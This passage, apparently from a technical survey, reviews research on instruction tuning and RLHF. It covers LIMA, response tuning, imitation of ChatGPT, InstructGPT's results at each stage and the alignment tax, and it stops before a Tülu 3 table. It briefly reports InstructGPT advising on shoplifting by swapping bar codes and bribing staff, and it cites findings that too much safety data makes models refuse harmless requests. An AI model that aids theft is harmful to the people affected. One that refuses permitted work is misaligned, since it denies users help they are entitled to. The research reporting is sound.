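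The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These four models had different base models from LIMA's, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of tuning.

The fifth competitor, Alpaca 65B, was tuned from the same base model on 52,000 machine-generated examples, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA. This shows that 1,000 careful examples can beat 52,000 weaker ones, but not whether 52,000 careful examples would do better still. Zhou and colleagues tested quantity separately by tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers. A 16-fold increase did not improve helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. That is good evidence of diminishing returns for chat data from one source,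 though a helpfulness grade can miss gains in accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues examined LIMA's answers to 50 test prompts, 43 of which had a training example in a roughly similar format. They rated 50% of the answers excellent and 12% failures. On 20 prompts with no such training example, they rated 45% excellent and 20% failures. The sample is small, but LIMA clearly could answer requests unlike those in its training data.

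Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA in live dialogue. The original model, trained only on single exchanges, failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they retrained it with 30 dialogues added, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that tuning draws on existing abilities.

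### Which tokens change after tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base versions one token at a time:

1. Give a request to the tuned model and let it write a full answer, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, give the base model the same request and the tuned model's answer so far.
3. Find where the tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's candidates.

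The main comparison used 1,000 requests and the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The chat version had been through both SFT and RLHF. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were often words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the tone or begin a refusal. In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's size were mostly the base model's first choices. The two models differed most near the start of a response.

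These percentages understate the change. In a 250-token answer, 7.8% is about 20 positions where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and any one of them could have changed the rest of the answer. The base model was also continuing the tuned model's text rather than its own. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves and still have no simple way to find the other 5%.

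Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because the base model writes the whole answer itself. They put a general description of a good assistant and three fixed examples before every request, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers restate the question, give a detailed list and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety. The averages were:

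| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with the three-example prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The two stronger base models did slightly better with the prompt than with their developers' tuning. Style contributed a lot to the prompt's results. Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with ordinary examples in plain style, so the restyled answers and the description of the assistant together added more than a point. Some of that gain may be due to the judge's bias towards lists and friendly summaries. The prompted models were weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models may still need tuning for those tasks and for work as agents.

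### Tuning without instructions

If a base model can already match responses to instructions, it should be possible to train it on responses alone, a method called response tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing every instruction in the LIMA examples with an empty string and training on the responses. At test time, the model received instructions as usual.

The response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of comparisons against the same base model tuned on complete LIMA examples, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%. An automatic judge that corrects for length scored the comparisons. With OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining, the rates were 43.7% and 4.7%. Some LIMA responses begin by rephrasing the question, which might have shown the model how answers relate to questions. Removing most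 of that rephrasing left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged.

A separate test suggests why this works. Hewitt and colleagues gave models an instruction with two good responses, one written for that instruction and one for a different instruction. The base Llama 2 assigned the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. A base model can rank the right response above the wrong one and still produce neither, if it assigns a higher probability to some other text, such as another question. Response tuning makes text that looks like an answer more likely in general, and the base model's existing ranking then favours the answer that fits the instruction.

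The tuning data doesn't have to resemble the desired answers. Hewitt and colleagues also tuned separate copies of Llama 2, each on a single type of task, and tested them on general requests. The copy trained on mathematics word problems won 23.7% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, followed by those trained on poems (22.9%), short Python programs (16.9%) and recipes (14.6%). The copy trained on chess won only 2.1%, because it answered almost every request with a list of moves.

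They then replaced training with three handwritten rules: make ending the response more likely as it gets longer, discourage repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words. With these rules, the untuned Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, and clearly fewer when any one rule was missing. It still lost most comparisons, so the rules produce recognisable answers but not good ones.

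An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning more widely, with four base models and three datasets. On average across the datasets, human raters found 90% of the responses from Gemma 2 9B acceptable, and 84% of those from Gemma 2 2B.

Their results also show that pairing instructions with responses matters most for users who need exact compliance. On requests that a grader can split into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the requirements after ordinary instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. One request was for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before each question and separated them with commas.

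The models could even learn to refuse from responses alone. An and colleagues added 100 to 500 refusals, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them, to 1,000 ordinary responses. The tuned models then refused many unsafe requests, though they needed more refusals in their training data than models trained on request-response pairs to reach similar refusal rates. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it, so the response described the kind of request to refuse.

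An earlier result on task-collection data suggests the same thing. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), Kung and Peng trained some models with misleading task definitions. According to An and colleagues' summary, those models generalised to new tasks about as well as models trained with the correct definitions.

This evidence makes the third premise the best supported of the four, but whether it holds may depend on what the pretraining text contains. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. A recent base model may therefore be able to follow instructions because the developer already trained it on instruction data during pretraining.

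### Whether more tuning adds knowledge or skill

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. However, tuning on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. The broad data did not improve the models on exam questions or coding either.

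Some of the fall from 17 to 10 could come from the format of the replies. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a conversational reply can fail even when it contains the right name. Tuning on 6,000 short factual questions, with answers written by ChatGPT, raised the score to 22, but part of that gain may also come from format, because the model had practised giving short answers.

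*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) found that the training method matters as well as the data. It compared full tuning, which can change every parameter, with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. GPT-4 rated answers from LoRA trained on 1,000 examples as more factual and useful than those from full tuning on 326,000. LoRA also did better on medical questions than full tuning on 52,000 medical examples. Training with LoRA on 52 or 326 times as much data brought no significant gain.

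Ghosh and colleagues traced many of the errors to the tuning data. When a fully tuned model answered a question about the largest and shortest words in English, its answer included material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human evaluators linked 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases to a training example on a related concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. These links rest on the evaluators' judgement. The study covers only general-purpose data, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that tuning for a particular domain might add skills.

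Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, studied tuning for particular tasks. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy kept rising and roughly followed a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for example, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%.

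They also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Mistakes in format levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning kept falling with more data. The contrast was clear between two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%.

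This refutes the idea that 1,000 general examples bring out everything a base model can do. But the mathematics examples may have drawn out existing skills more effectively rather than taught new ones. An and colleagues found that the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of the same size, scored 55.7% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. The tuned Llama 3 8B scored 46.5%. As with FLAN, the fair baseline is the base model with a good few-shot prompt, and preferably its best score over many attempts.

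New facts provide a cleaner test, because a base model can't know about events that happened after its training data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 such news events and trained Llama 3 8B on a direct question about each, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then tested it on follow-up questions it had not trained on, such as who that artist's father is. Accuracy on the follow-ups rose from 12% to 37%. In a model already tuned on multi-step questions, it rose from 27% to 55%.

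Tuning can therefore add knowledge that a model then uses, so a strict version of the hypothesis is false. But tuning is often an inefficient way to add facts. When the researchers put the news event in the prompt instead, the model tuned on multi-step questions answered 71% of the follow-ups correctly.

Adding facts can also damage what a model already knows. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), researchers used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 up to 3,000 facts it did not know. More new data could lower its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so LoRA does not fully protect existing knowledge. The researchers tried to limit the damage by mixing in either facts the model already knew or paraphrases of the new ones.

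The dispute has since moved towards reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial. Researchers separately disagree about whether SFT or reinforcement learning generalises better.

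### Early generalisation and similar examples

If tuning mainly draws out abilities the model already has, performance on new tasks should improve almost at once. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on task-collection data and tested many checkpoints on held-out tasks. On Super-NaturalInstructions, scores for overlap with the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first 10 training steps, which used 160 examples. On all three collections, the loss on held-out tasks reached its lowest point within 50 steps.

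Such a fast rise probably reflects the model learning to give an answer of the right form. But the order of the data also mattered, which suggests that the content of individual examples plays a part. He and colleagues converted every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured how close each training example was to the test set, then trained with the nearest examples first, the farthest first, or in random order. The loss on held-out tasks fell fastest and furthest with the nearest examples first, and least with the farthest first.

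Next, they compared two ways of putting the data most similar to the test set first. One kept each task's examples together and ordered the tasks by average similarity. The other ignored task labels and ordered the examples individually, which gave a lower loss. Ordering by similarity also helped on two collections of ordinary dialogue, which have no task labels.

He and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation in instruction tuning is a form of generalisation between similar examples. Their evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and a few runs, and they measured loss rather than the accuracy of the answers. Their method selects or orders training data by its similarity to the test questions, so it is useful for analysis but is not a fair way to train a model for that test.

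The finding still weakens the idea of an unseen task. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether "The shop shuts at six" and "The shop closes at six" mean the same, then tested on whether the second sentence follows from the first. The training task is paraphrase detection and the test task is inference, so a design that holds out only inference would count the test task as unseen, even though the two items are nearly identical. FLAN's and T0's developers disagreed about this kind of overlap. Two items with the same task label can also have very little in common.

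Holding out a task type is therefore a useful precaution but a crude measure of novelty. For a finer measure, a team can find the training example most similar to each test item, then report scores separately for items with and without close matches. A gain from tuning that also appears on the items without close matches is much stronger evidence of generalisation. If the team uses embeddings to find matches, it can still miss similarities that affect the model's performance.

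Hewitt and colleagues' model tuned on poetry also learned to answer ordinary requests, which seems to conflict with the similarity account. Both results can hold if tuning has two effects. Almost any tuning on requests and responses seems to make a base model start answering, while examples similar to a particular kind of answer improve its form and content. The mathematics-tuned model roughly fit this pattern. It wrote ordinary answers to ordinary requests, often with a stray final number in the format of its training data, and followed its training style closely only on problems that resembled that data.

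### Choosing the data

To teach a model tone, format and when to stop, hundreds of good examples or about a thousand are a sensible start. For a skill with checkable answers, a team should tune on increasing amounts of relevant data, such as 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and plot accuracy at each size. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, more data is probably worth collecting. A team that judged the answers by their style would end the experiment far too early, because style can level off at around 100 examples.

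Variety in the prompts helps more than volume. Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 wikiHow examples, which all answer "how to" questions, and the more varied Stack Exchange set gave significantly better results. The sources also differ in other ways, so variety may not explain all of the difference. The evidence for filtering is clearer. With the source and number of examples held constant, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style added half a point on a six-point scale. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the LIMA approach for these reasons.

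Narrow instruction data suits a narrow goal, but it doesn't limit the model to that goal. A base model tuned only to write Python may also give medical advice or answer harmful requests. Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

Whether responses are human-written or synthetic matters less than whether the base model has the knowledge to produce them. LIMA's mostly human-written data beat Alpaca's synthetic data, but the datasets also differed in length, source and selection. Ghosh and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LIMA's long, expert answers copied their length and invented details when it lacked the knowledge. When they had GPT-4 shorten the answers and tuned the model again, its answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. Before training on detailed answers, a team can test the base model on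 the same questions with a few-shot prompt, then shorten or remove the answers that go well beyond its knowledge.

A model trained on poorly chosen data often gives confident, well-organised answers with wrong facts. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, Gudibande and colleagues' best model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely inaccurate. As they added more ChatGPT data, their model went from using a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT used one to 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two answers from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. These changes raise preference ratings, so a team also needs a factual test with known answers. If ratings rise while accuracy stays flat or falls, that is a warning that the model is learning only style.

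Loss on held-out data is not a reliable substitute for either test. On task collections, He and colleagues found it the steadiest measure. But Zhou and colleagues found that as they trained LIMA for longer, its predictions of held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while the quality of its own answers improved. A likely reason is that many task-collection questions have one short correct answer, whereas a forum question has many good answers and the loss compares the model with only one. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose their checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, using responses to 50 held-out prompts.

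## InstructGPT: both stages measured on the same model

Measuring what preference training adds to SFT requires scores for the base model, the SFT model and the final model on the same tests. Ouyang and colleagues published such scores in 2022 for GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The two stages affected different errors, and sometimes one stage reduced an error that the other increased. These models are old, and a current model may respond quite differently to either stage.

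### Prompts, labellers and compute

GPT-3's customers rarely sent it plain instructions, so labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on their demonstrations, offered it to customers in 2021 and collected the prompts they typed into its test page. The final training data drew on both sources:

| Step | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
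|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT set contains fewer distinct instructions than prompts. Labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several prompts from it by varying which examples appeared.

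Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labelling, after testing how well they recognised sensitive text, ranked outputs and answered delicate requests. Most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor to save money. Any two contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy.

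All three sizes of InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. In the reinforcement-learning step, each model generated 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, with the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ set to 0.02. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a weight of 2.

Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, which is about 12 times as much as SFT but less than 2% as much as pretraining.

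### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, but InstructGPT still won 71% of those comparisons. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour writing candidates for the few-shot prompt, and the reward model's scores determined which one was used.

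GPT-3's ratings rose with a few-shot prompt, rose again with SFT, and rose again with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT won 73% of direct comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

Customers had written most of these test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

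Labellers also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They were judging how well the answers suited these requests, and the small model did not gain the large one's abilities. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a plausible continuation, the small InstructGPT scored 55% zero-shot, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

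### Task collections and users' requests

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's task collection, and separately on about a million from T0's. From each run they kept the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest. For FLAN, that score had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model 79%.

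Those two figures exaggerate the difference between the kinds of instruction data, because InstructGPT had also been through RLHF. The SFT model is a fairer baseline. The FLAN-tuned model won 30% of comparisons against it and the T0-tuned model won 27%, even though the SFT model had trained on only about 13,000 prompts. The FLAN and T0 models were rated about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt.

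The mix of real requests explains much of this. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, whereas task collections consist largely of classification and question answering. Tuning on those collections gives a model many examples of choosing a label but few of writing an advertisement. Ouyang and colleagues add that public datasets may lack the variety of inputs that users supply.

Tk-Instruct, which was trained on task-collection data, beat InstructGPT on the held-out tests of Super-NaturalInstructions, so demonstrations aren't better for every purpose. In both experiments, the model whose training data looked more like the test did better. A team that needs a model for both kinds of task should probably train on both kinds of data, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest.

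### New labellers, languages and code

A model could win these comparisons by learning the tastes of 40 particular labellers. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers in the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy.

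The preferences therefore carried over to other contractors, but this is weak evidence about users in general because both groups came from the same two suppliers. The labellers who answered a survey were mostly under 35 and mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia.

The only evidence for transfer to other languages and to code is examples. More than 96% of the training data was in English. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The same request in Swedish got a story mostly in English. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a roughly correct explanation.

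The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not count successes, so the examples show that transfer can happen but not how often. GPT-3 also answered the programming question about half the time, so training had at least partly made an existing ability easier to elicit. OpenAI describes the whole process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and cites the small amount of computation and data involved.

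### False and toxic outputs after each stage

The announcement of InstructGPT included a chart of four measures, with a score for each stage. The last two columns of this table are subtractions from OpenAI's figures:

| Measure | Better if | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT | Change with SFT | Change with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Lower | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 | −0.034 | −0.003 |
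| TruthfulQA | Higher | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 | −0.018 | +0.207 |
| Fabrication | Lower | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 | −0.336 | +0.094 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | Higher | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 | +0.069 | +0.022 |

SFT produced almost all of the fall in toxicity and most of the gain in appropriateness. It also produced the entire reduction in fabrication, but RLHF reversed more than a quarter of that reduction. The entire gain on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, came with RLHF. Someone comparing only the first and last models would see that fabrication more than halved, but would miss that the SFT model fabricated less than half as often as the final one.

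The **fabrication** measure covers tasks in which the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article. One of Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts is a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed courgettes. The labeller's demonstration only names the ingredients. InstructGPT's list includes a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, although the recipe gives no quantity for either.

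The paper reports fabrication rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, while the chart shows 41.4% and 17.2%. The paper does not explain the difference. Its own chart pools the three model sizes and includes two versions of RLHF, with and without pretraining text, so the 21% may come from the other version or from an average of the two. If the final figure is 21%, RLHF raises the fabrication rate by 13 points instead of 9, but each stage still changes the rate in the same direction.

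**TruthfulQA.** No row of automatic scores in the paper's appendix contains the chart's three TruthfulQA figures, so they probably come from human ratings, which the paper plots without printing the numbers. This matters because two of the test's creators told the researchers that the automatic scores overstated RLHF's gains. An early version of the paper said InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but the version Ouyang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference says only "more often".

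The automatic scores still help distinguish informative true answers from true answers with little content. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 175-billion GPT-3 gave true answers 28% of the time, the SFT model 52% and InstructGPT 71%. For answers that were both true and informative, the figures were 25%, 27% and 69%. SFT thus made the model much less likely to state a falsehood, but almost entirely by producing true answers with little content. The two stages contributed about equally to the gain in true answers, but RLHF produced almost all of the gain in answers that were also informative.

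To measure toxicity, OpenAI gave the models 5,000 sentence openings, chosen to include many toxic ones, and used an automatic classifier called Perspective to score the continuations. The toxicity figures depend on an instruction to complete the text in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". They exactly match the appendix's scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, although OpenAI's caption describes the results as combined across model sizes.

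### Harms that did not fall

Without the respectful instruction, most of the improvement in toxicity disappeared. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.231, the SFT model 0.211 and InstructGPT 0.234. When the instruction asked for maximally biased and offensive language, the scores were 0.285, 0.256 and 0.400. SFT did not cause InstructGPT's higher score, since the SFT model scored below GPT-3. After RLHF, the instruction had more influence in both directions, which helps developers who ask for respectful output but also users who ask for offensive output.

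Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement in bias. Their tests present pairs of sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she", and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. The measure is entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the first sentence's share of the two probabilities. Equal probabilities give 1 bit, the ideal score, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. On the mechanic test, called Winogender, GPT-3 scored 0.735, the SFT model 0.503 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT fell to 0.696 and GPT-3 rose to 0.796. However, a model that consistently preferred the less stereotyped sentence would also score badly. The falls may show more certainty rather than more prejudice.

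Labellers also looked for sexual or violent content, encouragement of abuse and denigration of protected groups. OpenAI reports that these were equally rare in GPT-3's and InstructGPT's responses to customers' prompts, so an improvement would be hard to detect.

InstructGPT's handling of harmful requests was a more serious gap. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 appeared safe because it failed to answer and listed more questions instead, while InstructGPT gave advice that included swapping bar codes and bribing staff. Labellers had put helpfulness first during training, and the researchers left training the model to refuse for later work.

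Some milder faults may also have come from the labelling. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, InstructGPT first answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged labellers to reward expressions of uncertainty, and that the reward model learned to do the same. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. For example, it offered several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. The researchers think this happened because the training set had too few questions with false premises.

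### Why the stage-by-stage changes are approximate

RLHF started from a different SFT model than the one in the table, so the difference between the SFT and InstructGPT scores doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table for 16 passes through the demonstrations. For RLHF, they started from another copy of GPT-3, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Labellers' ratings of the final models depended little on such choices, but they report no fabrication or TruthfulQA scores for the starting model. Some of the 9-point rise in fabrication could come from the difference between the two SFT runs.

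The two stages also used different prompts. Labellers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, while all the reinforcement-learning prompts came from customers, as did the test prompts. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model may therefore partly reflect training on prompts more like those in the test. The experiment did not include an SFT model trained on demonstrations for the same customer prompts, which would help to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the training objective.

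Preference data also influenced the SFT model. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the training data, but its reward-model scores and its ratings from people kept improving, so the researchers chose the final checkpoint by reward-model score. This probably made the SFT model better at pleasing labellers, and if so, the experiment understates how much preference data contributed.

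Short replies may explain some of the SFT model's good results. Labellers rated its continuations the least toxic of any model's, but also the least plausible, and ranked them last. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or degenerate text. Its training data makes short replies likely, since half the demonstrations for labeller-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens. Brevity could also account for part of the low fabrication rate, because a short summary has less room for invented detail. Measuring how much would require comparing answers of similar length.

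Results from OpenAI's commercial models can't fill these gaps. According to OpenAI, the InstructGPT models it was selling in January 2022 used the same feedback data but a slightly different training method. Another commercial model, text-davinci-002, was not trained with RLHF, according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which corrects a widely read post that had said it was. Many other people later made the same mistake.

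### The alignment tax and its repair

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some tasks that customers rarely asked for. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, and worried that developers would avoid any method with a high one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

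where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after training stages such as SFT and DPO. A positive result means a loss. These are the few-shot scores of the 175-billion models:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
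| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Without the repair, the SQuAD score fell by almost 18 points. RTE improved at every stage, so averaging all the tests would have hidden part of the drop.

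The researchers reduced the performance losses by including the optional third term in the RLHF objective, which keeps the model training on pretraining text. They set its weight $\gamma$ at 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for each response the model wrote, which doubled the training time. The term removed the few-shot loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, with little effect on labellers' preferences.

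A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2, which is 100 times its normal value, lowered the reward substantially and still did not restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect translation, for example, if few customers ask for translations. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material.

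The zero-shot scores look worse. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2, so nearly all the loss was already present after SFT, and adding pretraining text to RLHF recovered little of it. But the SFT model's few-shot score on the same test was slightly higher than GPT-3's, so its low zero-shot score probably reflects the form of its answers more than lost ability, since the test measures overlap with a short reference answer. The model trained with RLHF without pretraining text scored poorly even with worked examples to copy, which is better evidence of lost ability.

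Adding pretraining text also brought back some of the base model's faults. On the automatic TruthfulQA test, the share of true and informative answers fell from 75% to 69%. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the share of true answers fell from 94% to 61%. In the human ratings, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that the method could revive bad behaviour from the pretraining data, and proposed filtering that data for toxic content.

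### The tax in later models

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later found a similar tradeoff between reward and other abilities. As the reward rose during training, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense scores improved at first and then fell. Stopping training early reduced these declines, as did limiting the size of the changes to the model, but both methods also lowered the reward.

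The InstructGPT repair needs text that resembles the original training data, which a team working with someone else's model may not have. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) uses the SFT model's parameters instead of that text. At each training step, its method combines the RLHF update with the change that SFT had made to the base model. This gave higher rewards and a lower alignment tax than averaging the parameters of the SFT and RLHF models after training.

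SFT alone can also substantially reduce performance on other tasks. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on a popular set of assistant responses and found severe losses on mathematics and exam questions outside the training data. Limiting how far each SFT update could move the model reduced these losses and left more room for DPO to improve it.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as unavoidable, and describes an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more general ability as its safety improved. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which a small amount of safety data improved refusals with little loss elsewhere, but too much made models refuse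 harmless requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety, preference and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

InstructGPT's scores support that recommendation, since the same training raised the score on RTE, lowered it on translation and left it unchanged on few-shot SQuAD. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, also measures the tax, by comparing reasoning scores before and after safety training and counting a tax only if they fall. A team can make the same comparison for each task after each stage, and should include few-shot tests so that a change in answer format is not mistaken for a loss of ability.

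## What preference training adds on new tasks and prompts

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version 73% of the time, but many of the test requests were of familiar types. Whether preference training helps with less familiar ones depends partly on how we measure improvement. A model can answer more questions correctly, follow instructions more exactly (for instance, by keeping to three paragraphs when asked), or win more often when a person or another model compares its answers with someone else's. One training run can change these three measures by very different amounts.

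### Tülu 3 after each stage

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, published scores of all three kinds after each stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, began with SFT on about 939,000 prompts. They then ran DPO on pairs of responses, some written by the SFT model and some by other models. The last stage was RL with verifiable rewards, on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives the SFT model's score and the change in points at each later stage:

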